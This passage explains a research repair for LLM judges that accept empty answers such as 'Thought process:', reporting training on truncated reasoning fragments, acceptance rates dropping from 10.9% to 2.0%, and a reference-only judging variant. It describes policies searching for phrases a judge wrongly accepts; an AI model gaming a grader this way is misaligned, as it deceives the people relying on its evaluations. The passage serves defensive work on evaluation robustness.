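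Zhao and colleagues' repair took fairly little effort. They had a language model write reasoned answers to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They then trained a judge on the fragments together with 160,000 ordinary examples. An earlier judge, trained from the same starting model on the ordinary examples alone, had accepted "Thought process:" for 10.9% of questions in the harder collection. The new judge accepted it for 2.0%, though the phrase was not among the added examples. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so this repair, unlike the adversarial training of CLIP, did not obviously reduce ordinary accuracy.

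The judge also became substantially harder to fool when the question was removed from its instructions, so that it only compared the answer with the reference solution. This requires no training, but it works only for tasks with a reference solution. A judge of essays or drawings has to know what the user asked for.

The repair covers the kind of empty answer that Zhao and colleagues had already noticed. They suggest also studying phrases from the end of a solution, such as those that announce a check of the work. A policy that trains against the repaired judge will search for whatever the judge still accepts, so developers who rely on such repairs need to plan for repeated searches. Zhao and colleagues have begun to automate the search for new empty phrases, which would let a developer test a judge before a policy trains against it.
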